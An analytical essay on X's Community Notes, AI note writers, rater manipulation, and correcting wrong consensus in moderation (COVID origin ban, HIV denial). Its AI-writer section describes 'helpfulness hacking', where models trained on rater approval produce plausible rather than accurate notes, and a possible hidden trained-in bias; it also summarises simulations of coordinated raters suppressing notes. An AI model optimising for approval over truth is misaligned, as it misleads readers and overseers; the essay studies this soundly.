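Alimohammadi and colleagues propose a method that stops rewarding agreement. It fits X's model as usual, then measures how far each person's ratings fall from the model's predictions for someone with that viewpoint and leniency. It then fits the model again, weighting each rater by one divided by the variance of those errors. A rater whose typical error is 0.2 gets four times the weight of one whose typical error is 0.4. Someone who regularly disagrees with the majority keeps full influence as long as the disagreement follows a pattern.

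On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, this cut the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7% and the median error by 28%. Better predictions could let X decide on notes sooner. But the method gives more weight to predictable raters, who aren't necessarily right. A partisan who always votes the party line is easy to predict, and so is a group of accounts working from a script. The chemist, who usually rates like her neighbours but disagrees with them about the pipes, would look erratic on the note she knows most about. The researchers' proof that their weights are the best of their kind assumes honest raters, and they leave open whether the weights would make people more honest.

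### How many people it takes to block a note

Outsiders can't tell which real raters act in bad faith, so *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) simulates 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes, with about 1.8 million ratings spread as unevenly as on X. The researchers set each note's true helpfulness themselves, so they could run X's published code on the simulated ratings and count its mistakes.

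The code hid 30% to 40% of the helpful notes when raters were honest and unpolarised. In a smaller test where everyone rated every note, it hid only 1.3%. Much of this problem therefore comes from sparse and uneven ratings.

The researchers then added raters who marked down any note they thought good enough to publish. X's filter removed most of these raters while they were few. Once they made up about 12% of all raters, they had enough votes to change the outcomes, so their ratings matched the final verdicts and the filter stopped removing them. From then on, the code hid every helpful note and published only unhelpful ones.

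A group that targets only one side's notes is more relevant to politics. When such a group made up about 20% of raters, it hid all the helpful notes on the side it opposed, while notes on the other side appeared as before. Where honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, a group as small as 5% could be enough to hide nine in ten of those helpful notes. This is the closest a crowd system comes to censorship in the broad sense, although it hides the correction and leaves the post up.

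The percentages are shares of all raters. X had about 1.15 million raters in the data that Truong and colleagues used, so 5% would be about 58,000 people and 20% about 230,000. Nobody has shown that a conspiracy of that size exists. The simulation spread its bad raters across all notes, but a real campaign would need far fewer people if it concentrated on a few.

### The heaviest raters

Influence over Community Notes is already concentrated in a minority of raters. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) examined about 184 million ratings up to December 2025 and found that a fifth of raters had given roughly four-fifths of them. On notes about posts by Republicans and Democrats, the most active tenth of raters were the most polarised. Their ratings leaned towards defending Republican posts, while raters as a whole leaned slightly the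 other way.

The researchers then reran X's algorithm without the most active raters. Removing the top ten hid 4,587 of the 152,565 displayed notes, or 3%, and another 7,768 notes lost their Not Helpful status. When the researchers removed the top 10,000, who make up fewer than 1% of raters, the old and new lists of Not Helpful notes overlapped by only 69%.

Ten raters have a lot of influence here, but that isn't evidence of capture. The formula holds back notes with few ratings, so deleting any large batch of ratings will push some notes below the threshold. The study doesn't compare its result with deleting the same number of ratings at random. The ten raters also helped the 4,587 notes appear, so without them the site would have displayed fewer corrections. The danger is that they leave or that somebody recruits them.

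### What X has changed

Bad actors can also try to get a poor note published. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) used simulations to show that coordinated accounts could make support for a note look broader than it was. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes, and X put a defence in place before the paper came out.

The defence compares a note's score with the score it would get using only ratings that X had requested from contributors. If the two differ too much, X doesn't display the note. Organisers can't choose whom X asks, so if X asked one contributor in a hundred, they would need about a hundred times as many accounts.

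Selvam and colleagues list other safeguards. X looks for groups of accounts that rate suspiciously alike, and can discard their ratings. It recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters, and a note whose score falls too far must collect more ratings. To get Helpful status, a note also needs at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint line.

Apart from the search for accounts that rate alike, these safeguards can only stop or delay a note. They protect against planted notes but do little against the campaign Truong and colleagues simulated, in which people vote good notes down. Selvam and colleagues acknowledge that some defences slow useful notes. X could also watch for suppression by investigating sudden falls in the share of one side's notes that appear. In the simulation, that share fell from about 20% to 1% for the targeted side.

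None of these changes affects Rating Impact, so X has done more about capture than about conformity.

### Grading by one's own past verdicts

The filter in Truong and colleagues' simulation can fail without anyone acting in bad faith. Any system that grades judges by how often they agree with its verdicts can detect an error one judge makes alone, but not an error most of them share. When the shared error is large enough to decide the verdicts, the judges who avoid it get bad grades. If the system then reduces their influence, the next round of verdicts will look more unanimous and the measured error rate will fall.

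The same thing can happen to paid moderators whose bonuses depend on matching their colleagues, to a classifier that its owner retrains on its own past removals, or to an AI note writer that learns from raters' approval. Software makes the problem worse in one respect, because a human dissenter may keep arguing after losing influence, while retraining removes the disagreement from the model.

The remedy is to check some judgments against evidence that the contributors did not produce. For example, contributors who backed the accurate notes on the Spencer Pratt rumour got no credit, although the county's results had proved them right. X could revisit notes on claims that have since been settled and credit everyone who judged them correctly, including those the crowd outvoted. Someone would have to decide which claims count as settled, and by whose evidence. That is fairly easy for an election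 count, but for the tap water case it would mean relying on a laboratory independent of the water authority.

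## What changes when AI writes the notes?

Community Notes depends on volunteers to write and rate notes, and their notes often come too late to matter. On 2 September 2025, X admitted the first AI note writer, a program that drafts notes with a language model and submits them. Contributors rate these drafts on a form that marks them as AI-generated, and the same formula scores every note, whether a person or an AI wrote it. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own engineers, describes the results. By September 2026, X was displaying 86% more notes a day than before it admitted AI writers.

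Software does the research, but human raters still decide which notes are shown. Their approval was a fair sign of quality when volunteers wrote the notes, but it may be a less reliable sign once companies train programs to win it.

### How a program qualifies

A developer first submits 50 test notes, which raters don't see. At least 95% of the notes must have links that load, and a classifier must find no harassment or abuse in at least 98% of them. A model called ClaimOpinion, which X trained on past ratings, then scores how well each note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion. At least 30% of the test notes must score higher than the weakest fifth of past Helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score as low as the weakest twentieth.

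By mid-2026, 65 accounts had started this process and 32 had published notes for rating. Of the other 33, only five failed the ClaimOpinion check, and most of the rest stopped. None of the checks establishes whether a note is true. For example, a link that loads can lead to a page that contradicts the note.

Once admitted, an account can submit more notes a day if its earlier ones did well. X calculates

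hit rate = (Helpful notes − Not Helpful notes) / all notes,

leaving out recent notes that have neither a status nor ten ratings. A hit rate of 5% allows 15 notes a day, 10% allows 50, 15% allows 200, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. By the same measure, people's notes are 10.4% Helpful and 9.0% Not Helpful. That is a hit rate of 1.4%, which would leave an AI account with the minimum of five notes a day.

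The quota rewards restraint, but it also rewards choosing easy subjects. A note that raters can't agree on lowers an account's hit rate even if the note is accurate. An account with a hit rate of 7%, roughly the share of notes about the 2024 US election that X displayed, could submit 29 notes a day. An account that wrote only about scams, where 39% of notes became Helpful, could submit 500 a day if raters rejected few of the rest.

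Programs that write notes can choose posts only from four feeds, which X fills according to how many users have asked for a note and how good those users' past requests were. The smallest feed gets about 430 posts a day that several people asked about, and their median age on arrival is ten hours. The largest gets about 24,000 a day, including posts where the only sign of doubt is someone asking Grok whether the claim is true. Posts in this feed have a median age of three hours on arrival. X opens the largest feed only to accounts with at least 100 more Helpful than Not Helpful notes in the past 90 days.

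### From a request to a note

X itself runs the biggest AI note writer, called Community Writer. Miller and colleagues stress that it uses the same public interface as everyone else's programs and faces the same quotas.

Suppose one of the nurse's neighbours asks Grok about her post on lead, which puts it in the largest feed. To decide whether the post is worth a note, the Community Writer first uses a model to estimate the chance that any note on it would become Helpful. The model considers the post's text, its views and replies, the size of the nurse's following, and what happened to earlier notes on her posts. In June 2026 it passed only 17% of the posts in the largest feed, but these included about three-quarters of those on which a person's note became Helpful.

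Two language models then research the claim on the web and on X. One is Grok 4.20, which works from a long set of instructions, and the other is a version of Grok that X trained further on Community Notes data. Either can decline to write if the post isn't misleading or the evidence is too thin. Otherwise each writes up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion picks each model's best draft.

Three more models screen the drafts. One predicts whether raters would find the note helpful. Another compares the draft with the last 100 Helpful notes and the last 100 that raters disliked, to avoid repeating recent mistakes. For posts with pictures or video, the third compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages. If a note says a photograph is old, for example, the source has to contain that photograph.

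If no note goes out, the program may try again after 45 minutes. If a note goes out but doesn't become Helpful, the program considers a revision after one hour and again after three. Meanwhile, a deletion model checks the ratings every minute from the third minute on. It uses the counts of helpful and unhelpful ratings from each part of the viewpoint line to withdraw notes it predicts will fail.

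In June 2026 the Community Writer drafted notes for about 240,000 posts, submitted notes on about 40,000 of them, and got about 3,600 displayed, which made it the largest source of corrections on X. It wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of Helpful ones but used only 22% of contributors' ratings, in large part because it withdraws failing notes before many people have rated them.

Screening for likely approval both before and after a note is written probably worsens the shortage of notes on divisive subjects. If a politician's posts attract only deadlocked notes, the model that picks posts will rank them low. If the program writes a note anyway, the deletion model may remove it after a few ratings show the usual split, before a slower consensus can form. Miller and colleagues do not test for this. They count every deleted note as "low quality", along with the notes that raters rejected,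 even if a deleted note was accurate and only one camp disliked it.

### Do raters prefer the AI's notes?

The best independent test is Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026). The two MIT researchers built their own AI note writer, ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026, and compared the 1,614 notes it submitted with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts. R Street Institute's larger study, *AI Writers on Community Notes*, covered all 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, of which 24 AI accounts had written 31,464. The two studies' findings seem to contradict each other.

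| | AI notes | People's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful, Li and Bakker | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Helpful, R Street Institute | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Not Helpful, Li and Bakker | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Not Helpful, R Street Institute | 2.3% | 4.1% |

Both find that raters reject AI notes less often. Their results on Helpful notes differ mainly because they compare different things. R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, compared all AI notes with all notes by people. AI programs get posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about any post. Nearly a fifth of people's notes argue that a post is *not* misleading, and X doesn't display those. Leaving them out raises people's success rate from 8.9% to about 11%, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

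Li and Bakker's comparison, by contrast, is unfair to the AI notes. Their program could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. The AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for the human notes. Since the formula holds back notes with few ratings, some good AI notes would have failed because they were late.

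To get around this, they analysed the individual ratings, scored from 0 to 1. For a rater at position *x* on the viewpoint line, where negative is left and positive is right, their model estimates the advantage of an AI note as

0.104 − 0.087*x* − 0.190*x*².

A rater in the middle of the political spectrum scores AI notes about a tenth of a point higher than people's notes. The advantage is also 0.10 for a rater at −0.5 (on the left), but it falls to 0.01 at +0.5 (on the right), and at +0.8 people's notes score 0.09 higher. When the researchers sorted raters into left, neutral and right, AI notes had a higher average share of helpful ratings in all three groups, which supports their claim that AI notes appeal across the spectrum. But the appeal is much weaker on the right, and AI writers that dominate the programme could gradually lose those raters.

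Li and Bakker also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes averaged 0.21 and people's notes 0.18, a statistically significant but small difference. Both averages were below the 0.40 a note needs to appear. Raters praised the AI notes' neutral language and sources. The AI notes' advantage was largest on posts about health and conspiracy theories, and small or absent on posts about AI-generated content.

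R Street found that AI notes did better than people's on politics too, with 15.8% of AI notes becoming Helpful compared with 5.7% of people's. That is the best evidence against my suspicion that automation must make undermoderation worse, although it predates most of the Community Writer's growth and doesn't compare notes on the same posts. The most common complaint about AI notes, made in half of the unhelpful ratings that gave a reason, was that they weren't needed. In one example, a program correctly identified a character in a meme but missed the joke.

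### A bot for the midterms

The researcher Renée DiResta learned how much these programs depend on other people's work when she built one to correct rumours about the 2026 midterm elections. Several models sort the requests, draft notes and check one another's drafts, and DiResta approves each note before it goes to raters. The program can look up a polling place's hours if it can open the page. But many state and local government sites block automated visitors, and so do social platforms, where officials often post their explanations. The program then has to wait for a reporter or fact-checker to publish the same facts.

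New rumours are even harder to check, because someone with first-hand knowledge has to find out what happened, and on election day those people are busy running the election.

Raters also did not approve some accurate notes, including one from her program that addressed a false story that the Texas politician James Talarico had been hospitalised in a mental institution. The large number of AI notes had not solved the wider problem by October, when eNCA's *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reported that the system had missed the vast majority of false midterm claims a study examined, including some that Elon Musk promoted.

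### Writing for approval

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) introduced the idea of training on raters' approval, under the name reinforcement learning from community feedback. Three members of X's Community Notes team co-wrote the paper. A reward model learns from past ratings to predict how different kinds of contributor would rate a draft. The bridging formula turns these predictions into an expected helpfulness score, and the writing model is trained to produce drafts that score higher. X has since trained its Community Writer on what people found helpful, though Miller and colleagues don't give the exact method.

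This process relies on raters alone to check the facts, and few of them can check much. R Street assumes that a rating takes a minute and a half. In that time a contributor can see whether a note is calm, addresses the claim and links to a respectable site, so training will improve those qualities whether or not the notes are accurate. Li, De and colleagues call this danger "helpfulness hacking" and expect it to grow as models get better at assembling plausible evidence for almost anything.

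An AI might write two drafts of a note on the nurse's post. The short one says that official tests found the water safe and links to the water authority. The longer one adds that the authority tested only its newer pipes, and cites a technical appendix. If the reward model predicts that 80% of raters on each side would approve the short draft and 60% would approve the longer one, training will favour the short draft. This can happen without anyone intending it, even if every sentence in the short draft is true.

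The bridging rule provides some protection on political claims, because one side has a motive to look for the error. That motive is missing when the error concerns a technical, foreign or dull subject, or when both sides trust the same mistaken source.

A draft can also do harm before anyone approves it. In October 2025 an AI note writer with the pseudonym Zesty Walnut Grackle claimed that an MSNBC video of a No Kings protest in Boston dated from 2017. The video was new, and raters never approved the note. But CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that screenshots of the draft spread, and that Senator Ted Cruz relied on them in a post he later deleted. The program eventually posted a correction. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) found that the program had written more notes, and more Helpful ones, than anyone else that autumn.

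We don't know how often AI notes rated Helpful are wrong. Li and Bakker, R Street and X's engineers all measured success by ratings, which can't reveal helpfulness hacking. The 2024 study in which medical professionals found nearly all the vaccine notes they checked accurate came out before X admitted any AI note writers. Repeating it on a random sample of displayed notes, without telling the experts which ones AI wrote, would be cheap and answer the question directly.

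### How much do raters still decide?

Li, De and colleagues answer these worries by leaving all the rating to people. They argue that people trust Community Notes because of who evaluates the notes, so it matters little who writes them. This is a good argument as long as raters have time to evaluate the notes, have a real choice among them, and are not replaced by software.

Raters' time is already short, and about 88% of all notes are stuck at Needs More Ratings. That share has been steady for three years, so AI writers haven't visibly worsened the backlog. R Street calculates that AI writers' notes take 304 ratings for each one that reaches Helpful, compared with 908 for people's notes. But they need fewer ratings because software decides which notes raters see. In June, raters saw notes on only about one in six of the posts for which the Community Writer had produced a draft. Raters can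 reject the notes they see, but they can't approve a correction that the software discarded.

The range of writers has narrowed much faster. R Street expected AI to write 10% to 20% of all notes by mid-2026, but by June X's own program was writing more than twice that share.

| Period | Who wrote them | Share of displayed notes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Eight AI accounts | 5–10% | CJR |
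| September 2025 to March 2026 | 24 AI accounts | 13.9% | R Street Institute |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | Eight AI accounts | 50.3% | Indicator |
| June 2026 | X's Community Writer | 52% | Miller and colleagues |
| September 2026 | X's six accounts | 55% | DiResta |

In May, Indicator still described the people behind these accounts as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. In October, DiResta (2026), writing in *Briefing* with two Indicator journalists, reported that X itself ran the accounts behind most of the displayed notes. X's six accounts had written more than 90% of all AI notes in September. Twitter created the programme so that it would not have to decide what counted as misinformation, and DiResta and the journalists conclude that X has taken back much of that power.

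X defends its program by saying that it follows the same rules as any other, that its code is public, and that people still rate every note. All of this is true, and a program that wrote bad notes would soon lose its quota. But the notes from X's program aren't unusually good. About 9% become Helpful once deleted notes are counted, in line with the other leading AI writers and behind some of the most prolific people. Its advantage is scale, because X can run Grok and search its own posts for free. DiResta has to pay for both, and few volunteers could afford 240,000 drafts a month. X's program also posts the first note on 90% of the posts that another AI program writes about.

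X can't force a note past raters, but it can influence which posts go without one. If someone at the company told the Community Writer to ignore posts about the owner's businesses, raters would have no note to reject. The published prompts would reveal a crude instruction like this, but a preference instilled in training would be harder to find. Outsiders could look for one by checking whether X writes fewer notes on some authors' posts than on other posts with similar numbers of requests. They would have to account for the model that picks posts, which may avoid those authors only because notes on their posts tend to fail.

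Miller and colleagues describe AI writing as an addition to people's work, and point out that 42% of the posts with a displayed note have no note by a person. They infer that people saw the AI's note and were content with it. But if X now displays 1.86 times as many notes as before and its own accounts write 55% of them, everyone else's displayed notes have fallen to about 84% of the old level. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover slightly different weeks. AI may not be the cause of the decline, since Indicator reported in October 2025 that the number of active authors had mostly declined that year, before the programs could have had much effect. Whatever the reason, users would lose about half of their corrections if X switched off its program.

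Software is also becoming involved in rating notes. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* describes Collaborative Notes, which X launched in February 2026. Grok drafts a note when a contributor asks for one and people suggest changes, but the system decides whether a new version is better. Li, De and colleagues suggest adapting notes that people have already approved to similar posts, which would extend one human verdict to posts that nobody has rated. They also suggest having two AI models argue for and against a note to help raters spot errors. That seems safer because raters get more information and still make the decision.

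R Street goes further and proposes AI raters. Several models, trained on ratings from different parts of the political spectrum, would assess notes first and bring the promising ones to people's attention. Their ratings would be labeled and count for less than a person's. In a sense X already has AI raters, since models predict whether people would approve the Community Writer's drafts and can reject them. These models can't yet help to approve a note.

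If they could, the check would be much less independent. A program trained to write notes that past raters would approve would be checked by models trained to imitate those same raters, so a mistake that had fooled people before would probably get past both. Giving AI ratings less weight helps only while enough people are rating, and the proposal exists because there aren't enough. On the nurse's post, the models would reproduce how people have usually rated notes that cite a water authority, and the chemist who knows that the authority tested only the newer pipes might never be asked.

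## What happens when the consensus is wrong?

A system that uses a group's agreement as a proxy for truth will defend the group's mistakes as efficiently as it defends facts. John Stuart Mill published the classic argument against silencing people for disagreeing with a consensus in 1859, in the second chapter of *On Liberty*.

### Mill's argument and two replies

The argument has four steps.

1. People who silence an opinion think it is false, but they may be wrong. By keeping everyone else from hearing it, they settle the question for others as if they could not be mistaken. "All silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility," Mill wrote.
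2. They can't escape this by calling the opinion harmful instead of false. Whether an opinion does harm is also open to dispute, and nobody can judge that fairly without hearing its defenders.
3. A mistaken opinion often contains some truth that the accepted view lacks, and people find it only by letting the two compete.
4. Even if the accepted view is wholly true, people who never hear anyone challenge it forget the reasons for it and hold it as a prejudice.

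The second step applies to Meta, which cites physical harm and election interference to defend removing the misinformation it still removes. The fourth step resembles the starting point of inoculation theory.

One reply is that people have to act on the best evidence they have. Mill agreed, but thought we are entitled to rely on an opinion only if others have been free to refute it and have failed. On his view, the water authority can rely on its tests and keep the taps running, as long as the nurse remains free to dispute them.

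The reply works better for a platform, whose job is deciding what to show. A platform that removes a claim doesn't have to think itself infallible. It only has to think that removal does more good than harm. If *q* is the probability that the claim is false, *H* the harm that removal prevents if it is false, and *C* the cost of silencing it if it is true, removal makes sense when

*q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *C*.

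If a claim is 95% likely to be false (*q* = 0.95), a platform should remove it unless silencing a truth would be at least 19 times as bad as leaving up a falsehood. A platform can sensibly decide this way without being certain, so the word "infallibility" seems too strong.

A platform that bans 20 claims, each 95% likely to be false, has a 64% chance of banning at least one true claim (if the errors are independent). We can be that confident in the accepted view only because critics have had a chance to attack it. Once the platform removes their posts, it is less likely to learn that the accepted view has become doubtful.

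The other reply is that some falsehoods do harm before anyone can answer them. In 2020 Facebook removed posts claiming that drinking bleach cures COVID-19. A rebuttal the next day would come too late for someone who had already drunk it. Mill made an exception for similar cases. He would let a newspaper print that corn dealers starve the poor, but would punish a man for saying so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. That exception covers the bleach claim, and probably false polling hours on election day. It is much harder to apply it to claims about where a virus came from.

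### When agreement is good evidence

Both replies depend on a decent estimate of how likely the accepted view is to be true. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that expert agreement is good evidence only when shared knowledge is the best explanation for it. He looks for experts who apply the same standards, several kinds of evidence that point the same way, and agreement among people with different backgrounds and interests.

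His survey *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* explains the last condition with an invented case. In it, studies of patients, animals and cells all find that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, but tobacco companies paid for every one of them. The evidence looks varied, but the shared funding would explain the agreement as well as the truth of the finding would.

A public consensus can also hide disagreement. In 1956 leading American geneticists signed a report on atomic radiation that concealed major disputes about safe doses, because they feared losing authority to physicists and thought the public would cope badly with uncertainty. Open dissent is therefore reassuring if the dissenters get a hearing and the evidence still goes against them, and a field is more trustworthy if it rewards researchers for overturning accepted results instead of ending their careers. But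 dissent can also be fake, and Miller describes how companies and political groups manufacture doubt by demanding more proof however strong the evidence is.

Independence matters more than the number of experts. If eleven experts each have a 70% chance of being right and judge separately, the majority will be right 92% of the time. If all eleven rely on the same source, the majority will be right 70% of the time, though the vote may be unanimous.

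Political scientists have had the same argument about fact-checkers. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, objected that fact-checkers rate predictions as true or false before the events happen, and give one verdict to statements that contain several facts. Michelle Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that some of their examples came from outlets that don't check facts regularly or consistently. She also took the agreement between fact-checkers as a sign of accuracy. Uscinski (2015) answered that shared political bias would produce the same agreement.

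Agreement alone can't settle whether a claim is true, but this is no reason to throw out fact-checks that cite evidence readers can look up for themselves, such as a county's vote count. The objection that a consensus can be wrong is strongest where the fact-checker has only asked an authority for its opinion.

### Facebook's ban on "man-made" COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, Facebook removed false claims about COVID-19 that could lead to imminent physical harm, and left fact-checkers to label the rest. On 8 February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization (WHO) and other health bodies, it announced a longer list of claims to remove. In *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*, a page that Facebook kept updating, Rosen (2020) justified the removals on the grounds that experts had debunked these claims. Most of the examples concerned vaccines, but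 one was the claim that COVID-19 is "man-made or manufactured". Facebook began enforcing the policy immediately, and could remove accounts that kept repeating the claims.

On 26 May, 107 days later, Facebook dropped the claim from the list. It cited "ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19" and advice from public health experts. Rosen's update didn't mention restoring posts or accounts, and neither announcement gave the number of posts involved.

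The evidence about the virus itself had changed little, but experts were now openly saying that its origin was unsettled. In March a WHO study had called a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely", according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *WHO experts issue final report on COVID-19’s origin*. Eighteen scientists wrote in the journal *Science* on 14 May that a laboratory accident and a natural spillover from animals both remained viable explanations.

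Strictly, the rule covered only a man-made virus, not a natural one that escaped from a laboratory studying it. But AFP's *Facebook reverses ban on content suggesting Covid-19 is man-made* (2021) described a ban on posts suggesting that the virus came from a laboratory, and a moderator or classifier could easily have confused the two in the same way. The difference matters because most US intelligence agencies ruled out genetic engineering but still disagreed about a laboratory accident, according to *Declassified report shows Covid 19 origins remain a mystery* (Griffin, 2023).

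The origin of COVID-19 is still unknown. In June 2025, a panel of 27 experts convened by WHO concluded that the weight of the evidence suggests a spillover from animals (WHO, 2025). But China had not shared early genetic sequences, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about safety in the city's laboratories, so WHO's director-general did not rule out any hypothesis. One panel member resigned that week, and three others asked to have their names removed from the report.

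US officials are divided over the origin of COVID. The CIA now thinks, with low confidence, that a research-related origin is more likely, and officials told CBS News that it reached this view from the same data as before. The FBI and the Department of Energy also lean towards a laboratory origin, while most of the other agencies lean towards a natural one. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the true origin. In June 2026 the director of national intelligence went further in a statement about the former government scientist Anthony Fauci, *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*. The legal site Lawfare replied that the documents released with the statement do not show this. In November a retired CIA officer was still disputing the government's reasons for withholding records, as Kamb (2026) reports in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID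 origins records*.

The view that Facebook enforced may yet prove correct, but it was wrong to treat an open question as a debunked claim. WHO and the White House now disagree on the subject, so a platform that wanted to enforce an official consensus would have to choose between them.

### When defending the consensus saved lives

Miller's example of a sound consensus is that HIV causes AIDS, which a few scientists have continued to deny. Around 2000, President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa took the deniers seriously, and his government held back antiretroviral drugs. More than 5,000 scientists and doctors signed the Durban Declaration, which set out the evidence that HIV causes AIDS. A patients' group, the Treatment Action Campaign, sued the government.

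In July 2002 South Africa's Constitutional Court ordered the government to make the drug nevirapine available to pregnant women with HIV. In a Ugandan trial, nevirapine had nearly halved the share of babies infected compared with a short course of an older drug, so the ruling must have prevented many infections. Harvard researchers led by Pride Chigwedere later estimated that the government's delays in providing treatment caused more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005.

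The defenders of the consensus won with published evidence and a lawsuit, without silencing anyone, which is how Mill thought such disputes should be settled. But people died while the argument went on, and his critics can fairly cite those deaths as an objection to his view. Removing the deniers' posts might have saved some of them if it had kept patients from refusing treatment. But the most damaging denial came from the government, and a moderation system that took its facts from the health ministry would have flagged the scientists.

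### Why AI makes a wrong consensus harder to correct

A language model learns from text that ends at some date. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on 2022 data that names a company's former chief executive in 2025, as fluently as if the answer were right. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) shows a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, confidently repeating a scientific claim without accounting for its later correction. Web search helps only if someone has published the correction and the model gives it more weight than the older pages.

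Newer training data doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Hatevolution* (2025) tested 20 language models on hate speech from 2017 to 2022. Their performance varied from year to year even though every model's training data ran to 2021 or later. When the researchers put newly coined words into the test sentences, six of the models changed their verdicts more than 10% of the time.

Automation also applies each fact-checking verdict to many more posts. In March 2020, Facebook put warnings on about 40 million posts based on around 4,000 fact-checking articles, because its software could find copies of stories that fact-checkers had already rated. Each article led to warnings on about 10,000 posts on average, which is a huge gain when the article is right but repeats the mistake thousands of times when it is wrong.

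The verdicts then become training data. Facebook could delete its rule about man-made viruses in an afternoon, but a classifier trained on posts that moderators removed during those 107 days would keep giving similar posts high scores until somebody found and relabelled the examples.

Human moderators apply rules inconsistently. This is usually a fault, but when a rule is wrong, inconsistency lets some dissent through, so the debate can continue. A single model applies the wrong rule to every post on the same day, on every platform that uses it.

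Removal also makes a mistaken consensus look stronger than it is. Once a platform deletes dissenting posts, little dissent remains for the platform to find or for a model to learn from. Rewarding raters for agreement has a similar effect on Community Notes.

### Undoing a removal, a label and a note

Suppose a platform acts on a claim on the day a rule begins and learns 107 days later that the rule was a mistake.

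| | What the platform can still undo | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | It can restore the post and the account, if it kept copies and knows which rule it applied. | The audience has moved on, and nobody replied to the post in the meantime. |
| Label | It can take the label off every copy, since they all refer to one fact-check. | Readers who saw the label may go on doubting the claim, and any lost reach is gone. |
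| Note | Under X's current rules, the note's status locked 93 days ago. Contributors can propose another note, but few people will see it. | The same doubts remain, along with any reposts the note prevented. |

When the consensus is wrong, removing a claim is the hardest mistake to recover from, because the public can't see what was removed and so can't press for its return. If the system adds a label or a note instead, the claim stays up next to the mistaken correction, and a reader who knows better can object.

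A fact-checker's label has one advantage over a community note, which is a formal process for correcting errors. Augenstein and colleagues point out that professional fact-checkers publish their correction policies and announce retractions, while Community Notes has no formal correction system and relies on users to notice an error and vote on it. But a fact-checker's retraction helps only if the platform acts on it.

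From April 2020, Facebook sent messages to users who had liked or commented on COVID-19 misinformation that it later removed. From that December, the notifications included a thumbnail of the post and the reason it was false. Facebook could have used the same notifications in May 2021 to tell people that it no longer treated the claim of a man-made virus as debunked.

### Designing for reversal

The simplest change is to let a system answer "unsettled". That would have been the right verdict on the origin of COVID-19 in February 2021, as it is on the nurse's post. But in the 2024 experiment with ChatGPT, uncertain verdicts made people more likely to believe false headlines. A chatbot that hedged on everything would help people who deliberately create doubt.

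A model would also have to know when to abstain. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* tests one method, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether a fact has changed since training. The test used 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts with dated histories. Across six models, the classifier rated a random outdated fact as more likely to have changed than a random current one 80% to 93% of the time. That is promising for facts such as who runs a company. But what experts were willing to say about the virus's origin changed while the origin itself did not, and the test doesn't show that the classifier would notice such a shift.

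Labels could include a confidence level, as intelligence assessments do. But readers may forget the qualification, and the press doesn't always report it. Dawn's headline "CIA says Covid 'more likely' to have leaked from lab" didn't mention that the CIA had low confidence in this conclusion.

Saying who holds a view, and when, may work better than calling a claim false. Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024), in *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation*, advise researchers to describe a claim as disputed by fact-checkers or contrary to a scientific consensus, if that is what they measured, instead of calling it false. Platforms could do the same. A label on a lab-leak post reading "A WHO study in March 2021 called this extremely unlikely" would still be accurate today, whereas one reading "false" would have been wrong by May 2021.

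Rules could also expire unless somebody renews them, though Facebook's case suggests that the result would depend on what reviewers ask. With a 60-day limit, Facebook's rule would have come up for review on 9 April 2021, about ten days after the WHO study came out. A reviewer who asked whether experts still rejected the claim would probably have renewed the rule. One who asked whether anyone had been able to test the claim might have let the rule expire, because WHO's director-general had said when the study was released that the laboratory hypothesis needed further investigation.

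A public log of reversals would take comparatively little work. Rosen's page is a rough version, where each policy change is dated and the old rule is still readable underneath. A proper log would add the evidence behind each rule, the number of posts and accounts it affected, and how many the platform restored. After a few years, anyone could work out what share of its misinformation rules a platform had later withdrawn, and use that as a first estimate of how likely its next rule is to be wrong.

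## What happens when a government runs or directs the system?

Facebook took advice from health authorities before it banned claims that COVID-19 was man-made, but the decision was its own. A government can do much more than advise. It can run the software itself, define in law what counts as true, press platforms in private, or punish moderators and fact-checkers. The table shows what each would mean for the nurse if a ministry wanted her post about lead removed.

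| What the government does | What happens to her claim | What she can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the tool | The ministry's software finds her post and answers, labels or blocks it. | Sue the ministry, if she learns that its software acted. |
| Sets the official truth by law | A minister declares the water safe, and platforms must correct or drop posts that disagree. | Challenge the order in court. |
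| Presses platforms in private | An official phones the platform, which removes the post under its own rules. | Very little, because she sees only the platform's decision. |
| Punishes those who moderate | The fact-checker who could have confirmed her claim loses his visa. | Nothing, because she never learns what he would have published. |

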